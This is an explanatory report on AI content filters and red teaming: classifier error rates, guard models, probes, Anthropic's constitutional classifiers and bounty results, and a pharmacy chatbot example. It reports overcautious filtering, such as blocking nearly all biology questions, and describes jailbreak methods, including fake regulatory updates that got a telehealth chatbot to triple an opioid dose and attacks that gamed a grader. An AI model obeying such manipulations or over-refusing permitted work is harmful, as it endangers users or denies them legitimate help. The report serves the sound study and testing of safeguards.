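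At any threshold, the filter will block some harmless texts (false positives) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both at once, the developer needs a better classifier.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

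If *h* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then:

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct}=\frac{t\,h}{t\,h+f\,(1-h)}$$

Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change the result, because about 98% of blocks would still be mistakes. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would help far more, because the filter would then block about 500 harmless requests and 16% of its blocks would be correct. When harms are rare, developers therefore work hard to lower the false-positive rate by even a tenth of a percentage point.

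Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The filter in the example classifies 99.5% of requests correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time. OpenAI had the same problem when it audited the people labelling its data. Nearly all the texts were harmless, so the labellers could agree with the auditors almost all the time. The auditors therefore sampled texts that either the labellers or the classifier had flagged.

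Whether 95 correct blocks justify 5,000 mistakes depends on the harm. Most people would accept that many mistakes to keep nerve agent instructions from 95 people who want to use them, but not to keep spoilers from 95 viewers. It also depends on what the company does with the flagged requests. It can reasonably send all 5,095 to a weaker model, but closing 5,095 accounts would be absurd.

Filters also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters against chemical-weapons requests and found that false positives rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. A filter with a low average false-positive rate can therefore block a chemistry student's harmless questions every day while most users never notice it. Repeated blocks on one account are also weaker evidence of bad intent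 than they seem, since the student keeps asking about the same subject.

### Requests, finished answers and answers in progress

A filter on requests runs before the model writes anything, so blocking a request saves the computation needed to answer it. However, the filter has to predict from the request what the answer will contain. It also needs to check more than what the user typed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cyber filter on Claude Opus 5 checks everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and connected tools. The filter may therefore catch an instruction planted on a web page, but a suspicious file can also trigger it when the user's question is innocent.

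A filter that checks finished answers has the most text to judge, but the user has to wait for the whole answer. If the product shows the answer first and removes it later, the user may have already read it. Waiting is acceptable for an image or an overnight report, but people expect a chatbot's words to appear as it writes them.

After each token the model writes, Sharma and colleagues' output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This is difficult because harmful and harmless answers can begin identically. "In the final scene, the detective walks down to the harbour" could continue by revealing her death or by saying where the crew filmed the scene. Stopping too early blocks the harmless answer as well, but waiting too long lets the user read the ending.

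The software around the filter also has to respond in time. During the red teaming of Anthropic's first filter, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

Separate filters on requests and answers can both miss harmful content that is only clear when the two are read together. If a user and the chatbot have agreed to call the murderer "the teapot", an answer about a teapot looks harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then keeps checking the answer alongside it. This made attacks harder but cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the answers.

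### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations. Meta released a well-known one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticise the moderation services of the time for treating users and chatbots alike, even though users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot's answer falls under criminal planning because it recommends stealing one from a zoo.

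Llama Guard's prompt contains a list of categories of forbidden content, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The model replies with "safe", or with "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score.

Meta's training data came partly from red teaming. Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in 2022, had a Llama model write new answers, and asked Meta's red team to label both. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses across six categories of harm and a safe category. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. About half of all the prompts were unsafe, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic, so good results on this data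 are a poor guide to what share of blocks would be correct in a real product.

The researchers also trained Llama Guard to follow the list of categories in its prompt. In some training examples, they removed the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". A developer can therefore give the model a different list without retraining it, although it may work less well on categories that weren't in its training.

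### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier learns from texts that people labelled according to the policy, not from the policy itself. It infers the rule from what the unsafe texts have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open-weight alternative. The developer gives it a written policy along with the text to classify, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before deciding. If the television company decided to forbid leaked scripts, it could add a paragraph to the policy and have the filter apply it the same day. When the model made a mistake, staff could read its reasoning and reword the paragraph.

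OpenAI found that this flexible approach can still be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, and reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, an internal version called Safety Reasoner used as much as 16% of all computing. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant messages, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. When even that would be too slow, Safety Reasoner can check an answer and intervene after the user has started reading it.

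A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled examples would probably do better with an ordinary classifier. A model that takes the written policy as input is much more useful to a company that faces a new kind of abuse and has only a dozen examples of it.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes:

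$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

Here *a* is the list of activations at one point in the text, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which the filter uses as its score.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

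One token can produce a misleading spike in the score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe using its average score over 16 consecutive tokens. They also gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's score for harm was highest. Otherwise, training would have penalized the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score whenever the answer later became harmful, even if a harmless answer began the same way.

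On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 caught almost as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either one, since the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The best weighting was chosen using the same test data as the reported result, which usually overstates performance. An equal weighting did nearly as well, so the effect was probably small.

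Only someone who can see a model's activations can use a probe. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see them, so it has to rely on the supplier's probe or run a separate classifier. The probe's weights are also specific to one model, so the supplier has to train a new probe for the next one.

### Training a filter from written rules

A constitutional classifier learns from examples that a language model has written to match a set of rules, called the constitution. Anthropic developed the method mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The examples are artificial because people can't easily collect thousands of real requests for help with a nerve agent, and would have to start again whenever the rules changed.

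The constitution lists both forbidden and permitted subjects. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the permitted list, the classifier could learn to treat any mention of a chemical as suspicious, much as OpenAI's classifier learned to react to "black women".

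A language model without refusal training writes requests on each subject, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Programs then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red team adds new attacks. Anthropic also mixes in ordinary harmless requests written by contractors, then trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

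Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. For example, the filters could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point. This procedure is sensible because it makes the developer decide in advance how much inconvenience to accept.

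### What the two generations cost

The prototype that Anthropic's red teamers attacked in the first study was far too strict for a product, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. With better training and new thresholds, a filter for the same four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounted to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

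The red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, and a filter that strict is hard to get past. People often quote those hours together with the 0.38%, but that figure is for the later version, which the study tested only with automated methods.

The second generation of Anthropic's filter, from January 2026, runs a probe on every exchange. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the filter then combines the two scores. Fewer than one in a hundred of these exchanges ends in a refusal. The first stage can raise so many false alarms because each one uses only a little computing time and the user never sees it. OpenAI's two-stage system has the same advantage, but its first stage looks for a subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

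Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports extra computing of roughly 1%, down from 23.7%, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, down 87% from 0.38%. The reduction in computing is real and very large, but the figures Cunningham and colleagues give for their own systems make the comparison of refusal rates much less convincing.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
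|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers measured the previous generation themselves and found that it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop to 0.050% is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The older 0.38% figure came from a different filter and a much smaller sample. Even the table isn't a perfect comparison, because the systems protected different Claude models and some of the saving came from general software improvements.

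Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every query the filter flagged. If only 100 in a million requests are harmful, as in the example, most of those flags would be false positives, but someone would have to read the flagged queries to confirm it. The figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored real traffic without blocking anything.

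### Four kinds of cyber request

Cybersecurity content is harder to filter than weapons content. Most people never need the forbidden weapons material, but cybersecurity defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026, it published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment, July 2026 |
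|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
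| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as avoiding detection by antivirus software, because they are far more useful to attackers. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier can't reliably determine this from the text, even with better training, because an attacker can claim to have a contract as easily as a professional tester can. Anthropic therefore gives vetted users a separate version of the model, Claude Mythos, with looser filters.

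Like jailbreak ratings, the line between the two dual-use categories moves as rival models improve, so the classifier's training examples will go out of date even if Anthropic never changes its policy.

### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Someone who asks Fable 5 to look for common flaws in their own website is very likely a defender, but the request may still go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

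This threshold is deliberately low. It lets fewer harmful requests through, and Anthropic argues that it also limits the damage from jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary will only get through requests that were probably harmless anyway, and will need a better jailbreak for the dangerous ones.

The argument works when more dangerous requests also look more suspicious. It is weaker for a well-disguised request, which can be very dangerous and still get a low score. Widening the margin does not stop a request for ransomware that is disguised well enough to look like debugging. Anthropic accepts that such jailbreaks may exist, and also uses other safeguards, including refusal training and later analysis of usage for signs of abuse.

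The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. If the classifier blocks a harmless scan that falls inside the margin, it has done what Anthropic set it to do, but the user still doesn't get a legitimate answer. A developer that reports false positives should therefore say whether it counts these cases. Anthropic calls them false positives.

Anthropic said in its June 2026 launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The weapons filter's 0.05% can't be compared with this figure because it counts single queries and covers a much narrower subject. A rate close to 5% could mean an interruption every few weeks for someone who opens one session a day, and far more for a security engineer. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions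 (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The margin was even wider in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Launching early was reasonable for the many users who never ask about biology, but it was a bad deal for a doctor paying for the company's best model.

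Anthropic has since narrowed both filters. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, says users of Anthropic's coding tool should expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Fewer interventions can mean that a filter has become better at telling requests apart or that its owner has decided to allow more, and the count alone doesn't show which.

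## How do red teaming and content filtering differ, and can one replace the other?

A filter can't replace a red team, because it only stops the kinds of failure its developer prepared it for. A red team can't replace a filter either, because reporting a failure doesn't protect the customer who is talking to the chatbot now. The developer can retrain the model to repair some failures, but this usually makes them less likely without ruling them out.

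Suppose a pharmacy sets up a chatbot and forbids it to recommend any dose above the limit on a product's label. The label of Tylenol Extra Strength, a painkiller containing acetaminophen (paracetamol in many countries), allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and at most six in 24 hours. The pharmacy adds an output filter that checks each dose the chatbot recommends against that product's label. It also hires a red team to try to make the chatbot recommend an overdose.

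The rule is harder to follow than it looks. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, gave eight language models 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day. That totals 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum, but each dose is double the maximum single dose.

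### Three failures at the pharmacy

A customer with back pain asks whether four Extra Strength caplets would work faster than two, and the chatbot says yes. The filter compares the 2,000 mg dose with the 1,000 mg dose on the label, blocks the answer and tells the customer to ask a pharmacist. The filter protects the customer even if no tester ever tried that question.

Another customer has taken six Extra Strength caplets since the morning and asks about Tylenol Regular Strength instead. The chatbot recommends two tablets, or 650 mg, the normal dose. The filter checks the answer against the Regular Strength label and lets it through. But the customer will have taken 3,650 mg in a day, more than either label allows. The filter will make this mistake every time, and its log will show nothing unusual. A tester who tries combinations of products could find the problem in an afternoon. Without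 such testing, the pharmacy may not learn of the problem until a customer has been harmed. Once the pharmacy knows, it can have the filter read the whole conversation and add up the doses.

A third customer is short of money and asks about taking half of each blood-pressure tablet to make the box last. The chatbot calls this a sensible way to save. The dose is below the one on the label, so the filter lets the answer through, and a red team looking for overdoses would not count it as a success. Both miss the danger because the pharmacy forgot that too little medicine can also be harmful. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) puts preventable deaths in the United States from people not taking their medication as prescribed at about 125,000 a year, and cost is one of the main reasons they don't. A tester might report the answer anyway, but the pharmacy can't rely on that when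 it hired the team to look for something else.

### Side by side

| | Red teaming | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to make the chatbot recommend an overdose | Stop overdose recommendations from reaching customers |
| Timing | In rounds, such as before launch or after a change | On every message, while the customer waits |
| What it examines | Anything within the agreed scope, including the filter | The text or activations it receives |
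| What it produces | A report of failures and how to reproduce them | A decision to allow, block or reroute |
| How it adapts | Testers change their approach after each refusal | Developers retrain it, rewrite its policy or move its threshold |
| Typical errors | Missing failures nobody tried, or reporting harmless answers | Letting harmful messages through, or blocking harmless ones |
| Cost | Skilled people or computing time for each round | Computing time for every message, and legitimate questions that go unanswered |
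| Who answers for it | The testers for the report, the pharmacy for acting on it | The pharmacy, even if it rents the filter |

The most important difference is that a red team can adapt as it works, while a filter stays the same until someone changes it. When the filter blocks a question about four caplets, a tester can ask about another product or spread the question over several messages, as a real attacker could. But a fixed filter treats customers consistently, and the pharmacy can measure its mistakes over thousands of messages. A red team would be much harder to measure this way because different testers would try different things.

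A filter can both miss harmful texts and block harmless ones. In the tests for *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset based on platforms' own safety policies, guard models had much higher precision than recall, meaning that the share of harmful texts they missed was larger than the share of their flags that were wrong. In a pharmacy, where harmful messages are rarer than in the tests, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) attributes much overblocking to categories that are too broad. For instance, a filter that blocked everything about overdoses would block a question from a parent whose child had just swallowed some tablets.

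Some errors are difficult to predict without testing. If the pharmacy's chatbot looks up leaflets before it answers, an input filter may read them along with the question, and even a harmless leaflet can change its decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia documents changed input filters' decisions on about 14% of safe queries and a similar share of unsafe ones. The documents tended to push decisions toward "safe", so the filters produced fewer false positives but missed more unsafe requests.

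Red teaming is expensive for a small company. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls it resource intensive and recommends using threat models to focus on the most serious risks. The cost of a filter depends mainly on the number of messages, so a pharmacy with few customers may pay very little for one and be tempted to rely on it alone. It would do better to also have one of its pharmacists spend a day trying to get bad advice out of the chatbot. This would probably be enough to find the problem with the two kinds of Tylenol, though it wouldn't replace a professional red team.

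A simple filter with fixed rules would probably not be enough, even though dosing limits are explicit. Kousar and colleagues built a program to extract the medicine, dose and time from each question and apply the label. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right. The pharmacy could make this easier by having its chatbot state doses in a fixed format, but the filter would still have to work out what the customer had already taken, which customers describe in their own words.

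A language model can read more of these questions but may become too cautious. When Kousar and colleagues reminded GPT-5.4-mini to check doses, times and missing information, it stopped approving any prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering "yes" to every question.

### Where the line blurs

Developers can use the same classifier as a filter, to block answers before customers see them, or as a red team's judge, to score answers for a test report. They also train filters on red-team data, as Meta did with Llama Guard.

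This sharing saves work but can make a test worthless. Suppose the pharmacy uses its dose filter as the judge for an automated red team. The filter has already scored every answer it lets through as acceptable. The judge is the same program, so it will give those answers the same score, and the red team will report a success rate of zero however many overdoses got through. The pharmacy needs a different judge, and a pharmacist should read some of the answers the new judge accepts.

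The pharmacy also needs to test the filter with new attacks, because a filter trained on a red team's old attacks may stop only those.

### Testing with the filter on and off

A filter can hide a weakness in the model beneath it. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 requests for an overdose. With the pharmacy's filters off, the model complies with 200 of them. Tested by itself, an input filter fails to flag 100 of the same 1,000 requests. With both in place, the number that get through could be anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on how many requests defeat both. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the expected number would be:

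$$1000 \times \frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{100}{1000} = 20$$

The real number may well be higher, because wording that disguises a request from the model can also disguise it from the filter.

If the pharmacy tests only the whole system and sees 20 failures, it can't tell whether the model or the filter is preventing other failures. A much better model with a useless filter could produce the same result. The difference matters when the filter crashes, or when the pharmacy puts the model in a phone app and forgets to add the filter, because failures then rise from 20 to 200.

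Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, recommend testing safeguards both in realistic conditions and separately, because a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another. They add that if the model and an external classifier reject the same harms, or miss the same ones, using both may not help. Testers should also look for new attacks with the filter on. Replaying only attacks found with the filter off would make the system look safer than it is, because real attackers would try to get around it.

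*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that red teams decide what to test by starting with the safety case, the developer's detailed argument that its safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level. The red team identifies the assumptions the argument depends on and looks for counterexamples. The pharmacy's safety case might assume that checking each product against its own label is enough, and the customer who switched from Extra Strength to Regular Strength is a counterexample.

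Outside testers usually can't switch off a company's filters, and they may not be able to reach the system that matters most. In January 2026, for example, the red-teaming company Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, a telehealth start-up, rather than the AI system Doctronic uses to renew prescriptions in a Utah pilot programme. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard used fake regulatory updates to make the chatbot triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller.

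Doctronic told MedCity News that the Utah system is built differently. It can only renew existing prescriptions for medicines on a list of 190, and it checks doses against outside clinical databases. Another AI layer monitors the conversation, and unusual behaviour goes to a human physician. The programme excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said a researcher might get the chatbot to say it would change a dose, but the rest of the software wouldn't make the change.

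If Doctronic's description is accurate, Mindgard found a failure in the chatbot but not in the refill system. The failure still matters, because someone who already has the tablets can follow bad advice without a new prescription. But the person who got this advice had supplied the fake updates, and Pavelle said those updates changed nothing for other users. Doctronic's claim that the Utah system would reject the same attack is plausible, but Mindgard couldn't check it. Doctronic could settle the question by letting outsiders attack a copy of that system, first with the dose checks on and then with them off.

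A red team can't make a company fix the flaws it reports. Mindgard says that Doctronic twice closed its support ticket although the flaws remained.

### Whose rules should a red team test?

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to put a product's own safety rules ahead of "abstract social biases or ethical principles", mainly because the same answer can be acceptable in one product and harmful in another. A chatbot for novelists, unlike one that teaches children maths, may need to describe crimes. They distinguish the model from the product, which is the application people use, and from the system, which also includes the monitoring, staff and users around the product.

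*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and may use only what is in their leaflets. Suppose a user who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks whether paracetamol is safe for a headache. Even telling the user to ask a doctor could be a problem, because that is medical advice that isn't in the leaflet. This answer would probably score well on a general safety test, so a tester has to know the product's rules to see why its owner might object.

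Clear rules also make it easier to judge what counts as a success. Two testers may disagree about whether an answer is "medically harmful", but they can both check whether it recommends more than 1,000 mg. Wang and colleagues think this matters more than an overall score. They note that a team that stops after one successful jailbreak will report a 100% failure rate for the model, while a team that adds 99 unsuccessful attempts will report 1% for the same model.

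Wang and colleagues also want attacks to be realistic, which means prioritizing conversations over single messages, partly because filters have made single-message attacks easier to stop. An attack that needs unlimited undisguised requests is also unrealistic against a commercial chatbot, because the company can ban the account. The researchers therefore want research to cover how to monitor whole conversations and users, and how to fix failures quickly. Red teams should attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a forbidden task without being detected.

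This makes sense when harm builds up over many requests from a malicious user. It helps the pharmacy much less, because a customer may act on a single bad answer, and banning that customer would only punish the victim. Wang and colleagues accept that preventing each harmful answer is critical when one answer can do unusually great damage.

The bigger problem with their approach is that the company writes the rules. They acknowledge that a company may benefit from an addictive chatbot that is unhealthy for some of its users. If its rules don't cover addiction, a red team that tests only for violations of them won't report it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommended weaker painkillers to women than to men with the same symptoms. Every dose could be within the label's limits, and no single conversation would look wrong. A red team would have to compare many answers to notice the difference,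 and a team looking only for overdoses would have no reason to do that.

Putting product rules first also makes products harder to compare. If one pharmacy forbids doses above the label and another forbids all dosing advice, their failure rates measure different things. Scale AI's own FORTRESS benchmark avoids this by applying the same questions and criteria to every model.

Wang and colleagues partly address this. They want testers to look for harms outside the written rules, which might reveal the pharmacy's mistake about half doses. They also concede that testing against a company's policy may not capture the risks AI poses to society, and that researchers who study those risks need to define harm explicitly. Majumdar and colleagues agree that red teaming should look beyond the model, but put much more weight on the social setting in which people use the model.

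The priorities Wang and colleagues propose are right for a company's own red team, which knows the product and can get it changed. They are less convincing as advice to academic researchers, whose conference papers Wang and colleagues criticise. Academic researchers have no product to sell, so they are better placed than most to study harms that companies leave out of their rules.

### Can some prompt always get through?

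In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev concludes that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, so no amount of testing will make a filter perfect. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

His argument treats prompts as strings of text and begins with an ideal system that accepts strings of any length. A policy forbids some of them, and there are infinitely many of these because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless remark about the weather. The guardrails are a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

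The proof follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. Vassilev takes a large number *n* and considers the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Now suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for one of them. A search program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof. The search program contains some fixed code and the number *n*, so its length in bits is roughly:

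$$\log_2 n + c$$

Here *c* is the length of the fixed code. Storing *n* takes few bits (only 20 if *n* is a million), so for a large enough *n* the search program is much shorter than *n*. It would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

The conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from this. The checker can't verify a statement about how long a program has to be to output a prompt, but a filter doesn't need that length to determine whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev also takes his prompts from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof doesn't produce a forbidden prompt that gets through.

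There are also finite guardrails that no prompt can defeat. A filter that blocks everything is one, but it is useless. The pharmacy could instead restrict the chatbot's answers to a fixed list of sentences copied from the labels. If the list were correct and the software worked, no prompt could make the chatbot recommend a dose above the label's limit, but it would answer far fewer questions.

Vassilev's claim is much more plausible for a chatbot that has to answer almost any legitimate question in ordinary language. His examples of ambiguity support it better than the theorem does. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter that checks only the question can't make the right decision for all three.

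Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a developer could list every one with the correct decision. Vassilev rightly says that nobody has the resources to test them all, but that is a practical limit, and establishing it doesn't require Gödel's theorem. One branch of the second proof also counts the theorem as satisfied when the statement about program length is false, but failing to prove a false statement is not a weakness in a checker.

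Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, connects the mathematics to safety more convincingly. He imagines a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run and must never allow one that would open a safe. One program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules based on checkable evidence can approve every harmless program without also approving a harmful one. The gatekeeper can keep the safe shut by refusing whatever it can't certify, but it will then refuse some harmless programs.

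He states that his theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases come from adversaries and are not typical. Vassilev's claim has the same limitation, even if someone repairs the proof. Suppose one request in ten gets past one pharmacy's filter, while the only prompt that gets past another's is 300 pages long and would take centuries to find. Both filters can be defeated, but the risk of harm is much greater at the first pharmacy.

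Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails against them, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover from attacks that succeed. The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

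This is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem still applies. The update helps to the extent that it makes attacks harder, which only testing can show. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak are much more useful to a defender than the theorem.

Some of this testing can be automated. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, wants every change to a model, its prompts or an agent's setup to trigger a prepared set of attacks. The pharmacy could replay the conversation about the two kinds of Tylenol whenever it changed its chatbot. That would catch the old mistake if it came back, but someone would still have to think of new questions, such as one about half a tablet.

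## How well do filters hold when red teams attack them?

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its constitutional classifiers, the filters it trains from written rules to block help with weapons. One version went through thousands of hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against another version, after an average of 27 hours each. The two filters differed greatly in strictness, and the attackers worked under different rules.

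### The invited bounty

For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

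A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the same level of detail as the model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five.

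The filter let some harmful content through even though no one found a universal jailbreak. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the same filter might have failed if Anthropic had chosen ten easier questions.

Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this test is cautious. The researchers estimated the time from usage logs and participants' own reports, and got an average of 4,720 hours with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

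Many of the best reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also point out that no successful attack used the well-known jailbreaks that openly state a harmful purpose and work on unfiltered models.

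They argue that even a fairly good jailbreak is of limited use to a novice, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their simple model starts from the most successful participant and assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, with partial information the rest of the time. If an attacker needed a detailed answer at all of ten steps, the chance of getting them would be:

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

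The attacker's chance of getting every step from the model is 0.6%, compared with near certainty without safeguards. But this assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't find a missing step elsewhere. The argument applies well to a novice who depends on the model for every step, but much less well to a chemist who needs help with two.

The main limitation of the test is the strictness of the prototype, which would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

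### How much did the filter add to refusal training?

To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty queries on systems with different safeguards.

| Safeguards | Queries that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, an input filter and an output filter | 0.5% |

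Refusal training reduced the number of successful queries by about an eighth. The filters then stopped about 96% of the remaining successful queries. Even the model without safeguards gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filter.

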